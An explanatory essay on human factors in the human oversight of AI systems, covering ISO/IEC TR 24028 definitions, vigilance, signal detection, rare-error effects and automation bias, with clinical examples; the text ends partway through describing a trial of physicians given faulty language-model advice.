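# Human factors in AI system safety

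## What human factors means in AI safety

Human factors are the features of a job, an organisation, a working environment and human thinking that influence how people behave, including with machines. The field is older than AI, and much of it took shape in aviation during the Second World War. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, a lieutenant in the US Army, showed that clearer and more easily distinguished cockpit controls could greatly reduce what people had been calling pilot error, even with the same pilots.

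Human factors matter to AI safety because people are in a position to stop many AI systems from doing harm. An operator is a person who works with an automated system or supervises it as part of a task. An overseer is an operator whose assigned duty is to monitor an AI system and intervene when it goes wrong. The last check in a safety plan is often an overseer, whose effectiveness depends heavily on their working conditions.

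### A doctor checking a draft

Many people in medicine already oversee AI systems. Some clinics use "ambient voice" tools, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. For example, a doctor might finish a 15-minute appointment and see a draft note on her screen about a minute later. She has to correct and approve it before it becomes part of the patient's record.

The timing comes from *For the record*, a narrative review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare. It also reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by automatic speech recognition. Checking may be less effective for newer tools that summarise. A speech recogniser typically puts a wrong word on the page, where a reader can see it, but a summarising tool can leave something out. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to find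 because the reader has to recognise that something is absent.

That difficulty is a cognitive characteristic, the first of four factors affecting the doctor. She has to remember the conversation and compare it with a text that reads well without the missing sentence.

In simulation, clinicians took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft, which would add up to an hour and a half a day at twenty appointments (an illustrative number). Operating the software also adds work. In one comparison of products, signing in and launching the tool took four to seven steps, and most products then required the clinician to copy and paste the note into the electronic record.

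The clinician's organisation probably set her twenty appointments, and it also decided whether the time she takes to check AI drafts counts as work. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality of Generative Artificial Intelligence Replies to Primary Care Patient Portal Messages* says that demand for American primary care far exceeds supply and that patients' messages are a recognised burden on clinicians. AI drafting appeals to clinics because it could relieve that burden, but careful checking uses up the time that the tool was bought to save.

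The last factor is the environment, meaning the room where she works. *Introduction to Human Factors*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), lists lighting, noise, vibration and heat among the physical conditions that affect performance. She is less likely to notice a missing sentence in a shared office with a ringing phone than in a quiet one. Telling the doctor to be more careful doesn't change the phone, the appointment book or the seven steps.

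### Clause 3.19 of ISO/IEC TR 24028

The ISO/IEC technical report *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020) defines human factors in terms of cognition, job, organisation and environment. ISO charges for the report, but the Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition in 2022 that anyone can read openly.

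Clause 3.19 defines human factors as "environmental, organizational and job factors, in conjunction with cognitive human characteristics", and limits them to those "which influence the behaviour of persons or organizations". The words "in conjunction with" mean that an explanation has to include both the working conditions and the cognitive characteristics. For example, a twelve-hour shift affects an overseer because human attention fades.

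"Human factors" has a second meaning, which causes some confusion. Another ISO standard, ISO 6385:2016, uses it as a synonym for ergonomics, meaning a scientific discipline and a profession, as the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) records in its glossary entry *Ergonomics human factors*. A company may or may not employ someone from that profession, but it has human factors in the sense of clause 3.19 either way.

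The definition is not binding because it appears in a technical report. ISO says its International Standards provide rules and guidelines, while technical reports are "meant to inform rather than specify requirements". Clause 3.19 therefore sets no requirement for developers to meet, and enforceable duties of human oversight have to come from legislation. In June 2026, ISO still listed the first edition, from May 2020, as the published one and showed no revision or replacement. A committee draft with a similar title, ISO's *Information technology — Trustworthiness — Overview and concepts*, covers information technology in general, and ISO does not present it as a successor.

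In the same list of terms, "workload" can mislead readers looking for human factors, because clause 3.49 defines it as the "mix of tasks typically run on a given computer system". The list has no entry for mental workload, which is what psychologists call the demand that a task makes on a person's limited capacity to attend, remember and decide.

### The older definition from workplace safety

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had defined human factors two decades earlier. Its guidance booklet *Reducing Error And Influencing Behaviour* (HSG48, 1999) is still the key document for its approach. HSE's *Introduction to human factors* defines the term as covering "environmental, organisational and job factors, and human and individual characteristics" that "influence behaviour at work in a way which can affect health and safety".

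Clause 3.19 is close enough to the British text to suggest that somebody at ISO adapted it, but no documentary evidence supports this. Many neighbouring entries in the ISO list cite their source standard (the entry for "harm" cites ISO/IEC Guide 51:2014), while clause 3.19 cites none. It is therefore safer to treat the two as separate texts that differ in three places, and to examine the effect of each difference.

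ISO refers to "cognitive human characteristics", while HSE refers to "human and individual characteristics", which include body size, strength, eyesight, hearing, manual dexterity, personality, attitude and perception of risk. The ISO wording drops the physical traits and probably most of personality too. This narrower focus suits an overseer at a screen, who works mainly with attention, memory and judgement, but physical traits can still matter. HSA gives the example of colour-blind workers who struggle to identify hazards where the workplace relies on colour coding. An AI dashboard that marks doubtful outputs in red and safe ones in green would fail a colour-blind overseer in the same way, however well he reasons. A designer working from ISO's clause 3.19 could still fix this, because the dashboard's colours are a job factor even if the overseer's eyesight is not a human factor. The clause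 is less useful to an employer selecting people for a critical job, which is when personality matters most, because HSE treats it as fixed, unlike skills and attitudes, which training can change.

The ISO definition is also not limited to work, or to health and safety. This suits AI. A patient who takes a chatbot's advice at home is not at work, and a bank customer whom a credit model wrongly turns down is not injured, yet in both cases human factors influence whether somebody notices the mistake. However, the ISO definition (clause 3.19) has no test of relevance, so it covers anything that influences behaviour, including office politics and the weather. Under the HSE definition, a factor counts only if it can affect health and safety, so an investigator knows where to stop. HSE's narrower scope also helps identify somebody responsible, since employers manage health and safety at work.

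Finally, ISO adds the behaviour of organisations. HSE treats the organisation mainly as a cause, since its culture, resources and leadership influence what individuals and groups do. In clause 3.19, organisations both influence behaviour and have their own behaviour influenced. Why a hospital bought a drafting tool without allowing time for review, or why a laboratory released a model early, can therefore be treated as human factors questions. But the definition is also partly circular, because it has organisational factors influencing organisations, and it leaves room for vague findings that "the organisation" erred, with no particular decision identified as the error. Cognitive characteristics affect an organisation's behaviour only through the people who make its decisions.

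For AI oversight, the wider scope seems useful enough to justify its vagueness. Narrowing the focus to cognition seems mostly a loss, and HSE's longer list of individual differences would help anyone designing an overseer's job. The number of elements matters less. HSE uses three headings (the job, the individual and the organisation) and puts the environment under the job. It warns that interventions will not be effective if they consider these aspects in isolation.

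### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

A definition of influences doesn't describe the behaviour they lead to, so clause 8.9.1 of the technical report borrows four categories from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley on how people use automation. The report defines these categories differently from the article, which changes which cases they cover.

| Category | Parasuraman and Riley | Clause 8.9.1 | Example with an AI drafting tool |
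|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Operators voluntarily switch automation on or off | Automation enables people to achieve their goals | A doctor lets the tool draft a note, corrects it and signs it |
| Misuse | Over-reliance, which can lead to failed monitoring or biased decisions | Over-reliance that leads to an unforeseen bad outcome | A doctor signs a draft unread, and it omits a drug allergy |
| Disuse | Neglect or under-use of automation | Under-reliance that leads to a bad outcome | After many false alarms a doctor ignores the tool's warnings, including a correct one |
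| Abuse | Designers automate and managers deploy without due regard for human performance | Somebody sets up a system without adequate respect for the end user's interests | A clinic installs the tool and shortens appointments, so that nobody has time to check |

If a doctor signs a hundred drafts without reading them and all of them happen to be correct, she has still misused the tool under the original 1997 definition, because she relied on it more than she should have. This would not count as misuse under the wording of clause 8.9.1, since nothing bad has happened yet. The 1997 definition is better for safety, because an organisation wants to find this habit before she signs a bad draft.

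The terms misuse and disuse do not imply that anyone meant harm. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse as something people do inadvertently. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits of automation. The technical report covers deliberate deception with AI, such as a chatbot that poses as a real member of a dating service, in a separate clause (8.9.2).

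Disuse is the hardest of the four to establish. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of language models that draft replies to patients' messages. In real pilots, clinicians seldom adopted the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies, and objective time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. The low adoption could be disuse, but a doctor who ignores a tool that saves her no time may have judged it correctly. Establishing disuse requires evidence that relying on the tool would have led to better results, which a low adoption rate does not provide.

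Parasuraman and Riley attribute abuse to designers and managers rather than to the person at the screen, and they note that it can promote both misuse and disuse. In the table's clinic example, management removes the checking time and the doctor starts to sign drafts unread. An investigator who starts with the signature will find the doctor's misuse and may miss management's decision. Abuse can lead to disuse in a similar way. Parasuraman and Riley find that disuse commonly results from false alarms, which they trace to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. They also observe that this sort of automation tends to make the operator's role a by-product, consisting of whatever work the machine does not do.

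### Levels of automation

Machines leave people varying amounts of work, and engineers have had a scale for this since the 1970s. Researchers took it from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels range from the person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person.

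Oversight of AI mostly takes place in the middle of the scale. In the earlier example of drafted replies to patients, the software at a low level offers several possible replies, and the doctor picks one or writes her own. Further up, it proposes a single reply and sends it only if she approves. One level above that, it sends the reply after a fixed time unless she vetoes it. Higher still, it sends the reply and tells her afterwards.

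Moving from approval to veto reverses what happens when the doctor does nothing. If an emergency calls her away, a reply that needs her approval waits, while one she can only veto goes out. Requiring approval therefore protects patients when the overseer is absent, but not when she clicks "approve" without reading, so a signature requirement alone is weak evidence of how much checking goes on.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the single scale by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level of automation. The note-taking tool's automation is high at the first two stages, because the software records the consultation and decides what belongs in the summary. It is low at the last, because nothing becomes final until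 the doctor signs. An omission arises at the second stage, where she has almost no part, but she is supposed to catch it at the fourth. The single scale would miss this difference between stages, and the tool would look like a cautious one that only makes suggestions.

Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The doctor used to write notes and now proofreads them, which is a different skill with different ways to fail. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation more narrowly, as a device independently doing something that a human used to do. That definition covers the writing the doctor has given up but not the proofreading she has taken on.

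A single label is harder to apply to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little human input between them. A coding agent might work at three different levels in one session, reading files without asking, running tests and reporting the results afterwards, and stopping for permission before it deletes anything. The technical report is little help here because it uses the term inconsistently. Its note on autonomy describes autonomous systems as "not subject to external control or oversight", which would rule out any agent that somebody supervises, yet its definition of a robot refers to "a degree of autonomy".

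In an exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning share his more basic doubt about the whole approach. Models of types and levels of automation built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and their predictions can fail to match real-life observations. They also agree on a likely reason, which is that the outcome depends on more than how a person processes information. The doctor's case makes this plausible. Suppose two doctors use the same drafting tool at the same level of automation, but one has ten minutes between patients and the other has none. Both arrangements get the same rating on the scale, even though only the first doctor has time to read the note.

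## Watching for rare errors

A doctor with ten minutes between patients has time to read every draft note, but she may still miss a serious error if only one note in a hundred contains one. People tend to detect fewer errors the longer they watch, and they miss a larger share of errors when prevalence, the share of cases that contain an error, is low.

### Mackworth's clock test

Research on the first problem began with British radar observers in the Second World War, who flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay and watched their screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more of the blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why.

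In a study published in 1948, Mackworth tested members of the British military on a simulated radar display that looked like a clock. For two hours, they watched a pointer move round in single steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more gradually, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the early 1990s of what such research meant for tank crews.

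Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and they have since found it in a wide range of tasks. The fall is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it can appear within the first few minutes. Most of an overseer's decline can therefore happen on a normal morning, long before the fatigue of a long shift sets in.

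People also detect a smaller share of signals when ordinary events come faster, even if signals make up the same proportion of events. If this holds for AI outputs, an overseer whose tool starts producing twice as many drafts an hour will be more likely to miss an error in any given draft, although the tool is as accurate as before.

### Why detection falls over time

The leading explanation, the "overload" account, is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention, and a task that never pauses gives no chance to replenish it. Accuracy should then fall more steeply on harder tasks. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments that support this, in which accuracy dropped further over time when participants also had to hold spatial information in memory.

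"Underload" accounts assume the opposite, that watching demands too little. On this view, people begin to respond automatically, or their minds wander to something more interesting. Monotony should then be the main danger, and a more engaging task should help. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early versions, which blamed falling arousal, were hard to reconcile with the fact that people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Mind-wandering theories fit this finding better.

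The two accounts differ on what happens when a task becomes more complex, and experiments have produced conflicting results. When observers had to watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. But in other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention is a supply that runs out. Even so, they missed many signals from start to finish.

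The resource-control theory is a compromise in which the amount of attention stays constant but a person's control over it weakens, so more of it drifts from the task. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* reports that vigilance and executive control declined together. This fits the theory, but the two declines could also have a common cause.

False alarms also decline during a watch, which is another difficulty for all of these accounts. If people were only losing the ability to tell signals from ordinary events, they would have no obvious reason to make fewer false reports. They seem to become more reluctant to report anything, and separating that reluctance from a loss of ability requires some theory.

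### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory describes decisions people make on uncertain evidence. Suppose the doctor forms an impression of how suspicious each draft is. Wrong drafts seem more suspicious than correct ones on average, but the two groups overlap because some correct drafts read oddly and some wrong ones read well. She has to choose how suspicious a draft must seem before she flags it, and each draft then has one of four outcomes.

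| | She flags it | She approves it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| The draft is correct | False alarm | Correct approval |

Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong drafts and her average suspicion of correct ones. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much her suspicion varies within each group. Her criterion is the level of suspicion at which she starts flagging drafts. Lowering it produces more hits and more false alarms, and raising it produces fewer of both, but neither changes how well she can tell wrong drafts from correct ones.

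Researchers calculate d′ from two observed rates, the share of wrong items that somebody flags (the hit rate) and the share of correct items that she flags (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

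The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares that person with another who has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of item, the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, so the first looks better. But both have a d′ of about 2, and the second scores lower because they are much readier to say yes.

The theory can explain the decrement in the clock test and its successors as a change in criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many studies sensitivity did not fall and participants had instead adopted a stricter criterion, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Sensitivity seems to fall only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come fast or the observer has to rely on memory. People who train with frequent signals also detect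 more later than people who train with rare ones, regardless of how often signals then appear.

### Ten errors in a thousand outputs

A stricter criterion can be a sensible response to rarity. Call the prevalence p. When the doctor sees a suspicious draft, she should flag it if the expected cost of approving it is higher than the expected cost of flagging it. The first is the probability that the draft is wrong times the cost of a miss. The second is the probability that it is correct times the cost of a false alarm. Using Bayes' rule for those probabilities and rearranging, she should flag the draft when

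likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a wrong draft is to look this suspicious than a correct one. When half of all drafts are wrong and missing a wrong draft is as bad as flagging a correct one, the threshold for flagging is 1, so the reviewer should flag anything that looks more like a wrong draft than a correct one. If only 1% of drafts are wrong, the threshold rises to 99.

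The table shows the results for an overseer with a d′ of 2 who checks 1,000 outputs, 10 of them wrong, under different views of how bad a miss is. For the doctor with twenty appointments a day, that would be fifty working days of notes, with one bad note a week on average. The results hold if the overseer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones.

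| How bad a miss is, compared with a false alarm | Errors caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | about 1 | about 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 10 times as bad | about 4 | about 16 | 21 |
| 99 times as bad (neutral criterion) | about 8 | about 157 | 159 |
| About 730 times as bad | nearly 10 | about 495 | 495 |

The neutral criterion lies halfway between the two groups. It catches about 8 of the 10 errors, but only about 1 flag in 20 is a real error. The doctor would stop for about three error-free notes every day. An overseer who minimises the total number of mistakes catches about 1 error in 10, with almost no false alarms. An overseer can therefore miss rare errors because of the incentives, without any lapse of attention.

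An overseer who approved all 1,000 outputs unread would make 10 mistakes. The overseer in the top row, who reads them carefully to minimise mistakes, makes only half a mistake fewer. If a manager scored overseers on the percentage of correct decisions, the one who approves nearly everything would get 99% and the one who catches eight errors would get 84%.

The weight each error should get in the formula also depends on who bears the consequences. A false alarm takes several minutes of the doctor's time today, while a miss may harm a patient months later, and perhaps nobody will ever connect that harm to the doctor. A criterion that suits the doctor's working day could therefore be far too strict for the patient, even if the doctor has never thought about whose interests it serves.

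The way to avoid this trade-off is to increase sensitivity. An overseer who minimises mistakes catches about 5 of the 10 errors with a d′ of 3 and about 8 with a d′ of 4, with only about one false alarm in either case. Telling the same overseer to be more suspicious would move her down the table, and each additional error she caught would bring more false alarms than the last.

### Experiments with rare targets

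In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested the effect of rarity. Participants looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. They missed 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

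Some misses in such experiments occur because people see the target but press the wrong key. After answering "no" hundreds of times, a person may press that key again before she can stop herself. In one study, observers caught their mistakes when they could correct their last response. An overseer who clicks "approve" all afternoon could make the same kind of error.

That explanation fits radiologists less well. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, which raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the fourteen radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the fourteen later read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers. The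 radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. For example, patients' treatment depended only on the clinic readings, which should have made the radiologists more careful there, yet they missed more. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Combined with the miss rates, these figures give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The criterion seems to have moved, but the radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling the cases apart in the clinic.

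The radiologists called a fifth of the healthy mammograms abnormal, which nobody trying to minimise the number of mistakes would do at 1% prevalence. According to the formula for the threshold, their behaviour in the clinic is consistent with treating a missed cancer as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm. Professional values can evidently keep a criterion far below the level that rarity alone would suggest, but the radiologists still missed almost a third of the cancers.

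*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. The standardised difference was 1.8, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies reported more extreme effects, which may be a sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also had enough data to use, which adds to the uncertainty.

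When errors are rare, people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one and also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when threats are rare, people screening baggage look at fewer of the objects in each image and answer "no" faster. For a doctor checking a draft note, stopping sooner would mean skimming the second half. The simple version of signal detection theory doesn't account for this because it treats the evidence as given, whereas an overseer partly decides how much evidence to collect.

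One kind of error can also be very rare even when errors overall are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a smartphone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A doctor who corrects misspelt names every day therefore gets little practice at finding an invented allergy. The small corrections might even persuade her that she is checking well.

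Incentives can reduce the effect of rarity, though perhaps not cancel it. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. When reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger influence.

### Signal detection and the oversight of AI

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on reliable detection of errors, and that researchers should study an overseer's sensitivity, or ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, separately from her tendency to report. They group the influences on both into those of the task, the system and the person. Separating sensitivity from the tendency to report helps identify a remedy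 when oversight fails. An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones needs better information or more expertise, while one who can tell but doesn't report may need a different reward, or a manager who doesn't complain about false alarms.

Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, which complicates the measurement. Whether a transcript contains the wrong drug is a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before a credit decision can be judged unfair. Two overseers with different standards would disagree about which flags were hits.

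Unfairness may also be invisible in a single case. A bank employee who reviews one refused loan cannot see that the system refuses one group more often than another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of many decisions together. Someone who reads decisions one at a time could have a sensitivity to group unfairness close to zero, however hard she concentrates.

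These works are conceptual and don't establish how sensitive any particular overseer is. A low number of flags could mean that the AI system is very good, that the overseer has a strict criterion for flagging, or that she has stopped reading. To measure her sensitivity, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong, including those she approved. Ordinary records rarely contain this information, which is one argument for planting test errors.

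Organisations also use one AI model to check another, and the same measures apply. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models recommendations to accept or reject. Half the recommendations were wrong, and the customer reviews supplied with them always included the evidence of the error. Each recommendation also came with an account of the recommender's own checking, which varied in detail. On average, the models caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but more detailed accounts made some models reject more correct recommendations. The most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Anthropic models barely changed.

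A 99% hit rate could solve the problem of rare errors for some models, but not for those that also reject many correct outputs. In the earlier example, where one output in a hundred is wrong, a checker that wrongly rejects even 58% of correct outputs would reject about 574 of the 990 good ones. A person who had to review the rejections would still be searching for ten errors among mostly correct work. Chen and colleagues did not test rare errors, and their subjects were models, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when errors are rare.

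### From pictures to prose and code

The vigilance experiments apply only partly to reading. In most of them, the signal disappears after a moment and an observer who looks away cannot go back to it, whereas a draft note stays on the screen until the doctor deals with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between vigilance tests and medical screening. The clock test is a better model for overseers who watch a live video feed or an AI agent's actions scrolling past than for those who read documents at their own pace.

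Prevalence effects should carry over better, because they also appear when people can look for as long as they like. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference in the effect between kinds of picture, from letters and everyday objects to luggage and medical scans. That gives mild support for generalising, but all of these tasks were visual searches, and none involved following an argument or the logic of a program.

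A luggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, but a false sentence in a fluent text looks like a true one. The doctor has to check it from memory, as she does for an omission, and reliance on memory is one of the conditions under which vigilance research found real losses of sensitivity. Long spells of checking text therefore probably reduce the ability to detect errors as well as the willingness to report them, though this is inferred from much simpler tasks. A code reviewer can also run the code, which gives her evidence that reading alone would not.

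Prevalence is also harder to define in text. If one note in a hundred contains one wrong statement, and each note has fifty statements, the error rate is 1% per note but 0.02% per statement. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. Their analysis doesn't show how people behave at 0.02%, or whether readers respond to the rate per note or per statement.

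Participants who were told after every trial whether they had been right shifted their criterion more than those who were not. An overseer of AI rarely learns so quickly whether she was right, so the laboratory results may overstate how much her criterion would shift. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift in the opposite direction. As clear examples become rare, they start to count borderline cases that they would have let pass before. Judging whether a summary is "misleading" or a piece of code is "unsafe" is at least as similar to those tasks as to looking for a knife, so an overseer who rarely sees a serious error might begin to flag harmless wording.

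The worked example assumes that suspicion can be measured on a single scale with two bell curves, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that real data often depart from that pattern. The example also assumes that every error is equally hard to see. In practice, a d′ of 2 might be an average across obvious mistakes that anybody would catch and subtle ones that almost nobody would, in which case most of the errors that get through would be subtle.

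## Trusting an AI system too much or too little

The overseer in the worked example judged every output on its own merits. A real overseer also has an opinion of the system, which affects how closely she checks its outputs and whether she follows its judgement or her own when they disagree. She lets errors through if she trusts the system too much and throws away correct work if she trusts it too little.

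### How trust becomes reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an automated system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is what she does, which may not match her trust. A doctor might trust the tool that drafts her notes and still write them herself, or distrust it and sign its drafts anyway because the next patient is waiting.

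Their 2004 review describes a cycle that links the two. The doctor picks up information about the tool's performance (how often its drafts have been right), its process (how it arrives at them) and its purpose (what its designers meant it for). She may reason about this information, but she may also go by how the tool makes her feel or by analogy, for instance with other hospital software that has been reliable. The resulting trust shapes what she intends to do. Her workload, available time and confidence in her own ability then also affect what she actually does.

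Too much or too little trust can last a long time because it keeps her from seeing evidence that she is wrong. If she stops using the tool after a bad week, she won't find out when an update fixes it. If she signs drafts without reading them, she won't find the errors that would lower her trust.

Calibrated trust varies with how reliable the system is in each case, so the right average level of trust isn't enough. Suppose a doctor uses a tool that records symptoms very well but often gets drug names wrong. If she trusted all its output moderately, she would check the symptoms too carefully and the drug names too little. To avoid this, she needs to know where the tool is weak. Clause 9.11.2 of the technical report, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, therefore calls for clarity about a system's realistic capability, including the range of inputs for which people can expect reliable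 output.

People's stated trust in an AI system is only a rough guide to how much they rely on it. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted biased AI advice more readily also tended to say they were more likely to trust AI in healthcare, but the correlation was moderate (0.35). They answered after the task, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice.

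### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means favouring an automated recommendation over contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no warning. A doctor who skips the second half of an AI-generated draft because the last fifty drafts were fine may be complacent. One who reads the whole draft, sees that it contradicts the patient's chart and signs it anyway shows automation bias but not complacency.

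Complacency is harder to establish than automation bias. An investigator has to know how much checking the system's reliability called for, and then show that the person did less. A missed error is not enough, because even someone who checks as often as she should will miss some. To test for automation bias, an experimenter can show a person a wrong recommendation together with evidence against it and record which one she follows.

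Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person does something wrong because the system recommended it, such as prescribing a wrong dose that a tool proposed. In an error of omission, a person fails to do something because the system didn't prompt them, such as leaving an allergy out of a record because the system's draft didn't mention it.

Language models create opportunities for errors of omission because they tend to answer only the question they are given. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes 64 radiology scenarios that each paired a lung nodule with a second, dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the second one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of scenarios, and two newer Anthropic models did so in about half.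 The scenarios were artificial and other language models scored the answers, so the exact rates may not carry over to a hospital. A radiologist who asked only about the nodule would still have no reason to think the answer was incomplete.

### From flight simulators to mammograms

Experimenters first measured complacency in simulated cockpits. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 24 people steer and manage fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges. Participants had to step in when the routine missed a malfunction. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or about 56%, while for the others it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

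When the routine's reliability alternated, people detected about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment without the steering and fuel tasks, people caught nearly all the failures regardless of the routine's reliability. Evidently people could see the failures but looked elsewhere when they had other work to do. Consistency also seems to have mattered more than high reliability, because some people in the constant group had a routine that missed almost half of all malfunctions.

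In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce, and how often they follow its wrong recommendations. Eighty students flew a simple simulated flight, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. All of them had gauges that were always right. The experimenters told them this, and described the aid as very reliable but imperfect. When the aid failed to announce six events, the students who had it responded to 59% of them, while those without it responded to 97%. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time.

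These were students in a game-like task, and experts might do better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. The radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and saw ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the product credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

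| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience roughly doubled the share of cases that readers got right despite a wrong suggestion, but even very experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real AI product and were wrong 30% of the time, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. The experiment therefore measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, rather than how often a real product misleads them.

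*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that training protects against automation bias. Radiology residents with more training had about a tenth of the odds of showing it. That estimate comes from only 20 residents, who worked from written descriptions instead of scans, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Physicians with faulty advice from a language model

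A language model explains its answers in fluent prose, which could make wrong advice more persuasive or give a careful reader more to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described the design of a randomised trial in *Trust or Verify?* and reported its results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They used ChatGPT-4o to diagnose six written cases and were free to ignore its recommendations. Half of them saw sound recommendations for all six cases, while the other half saw deliberate errors in three.

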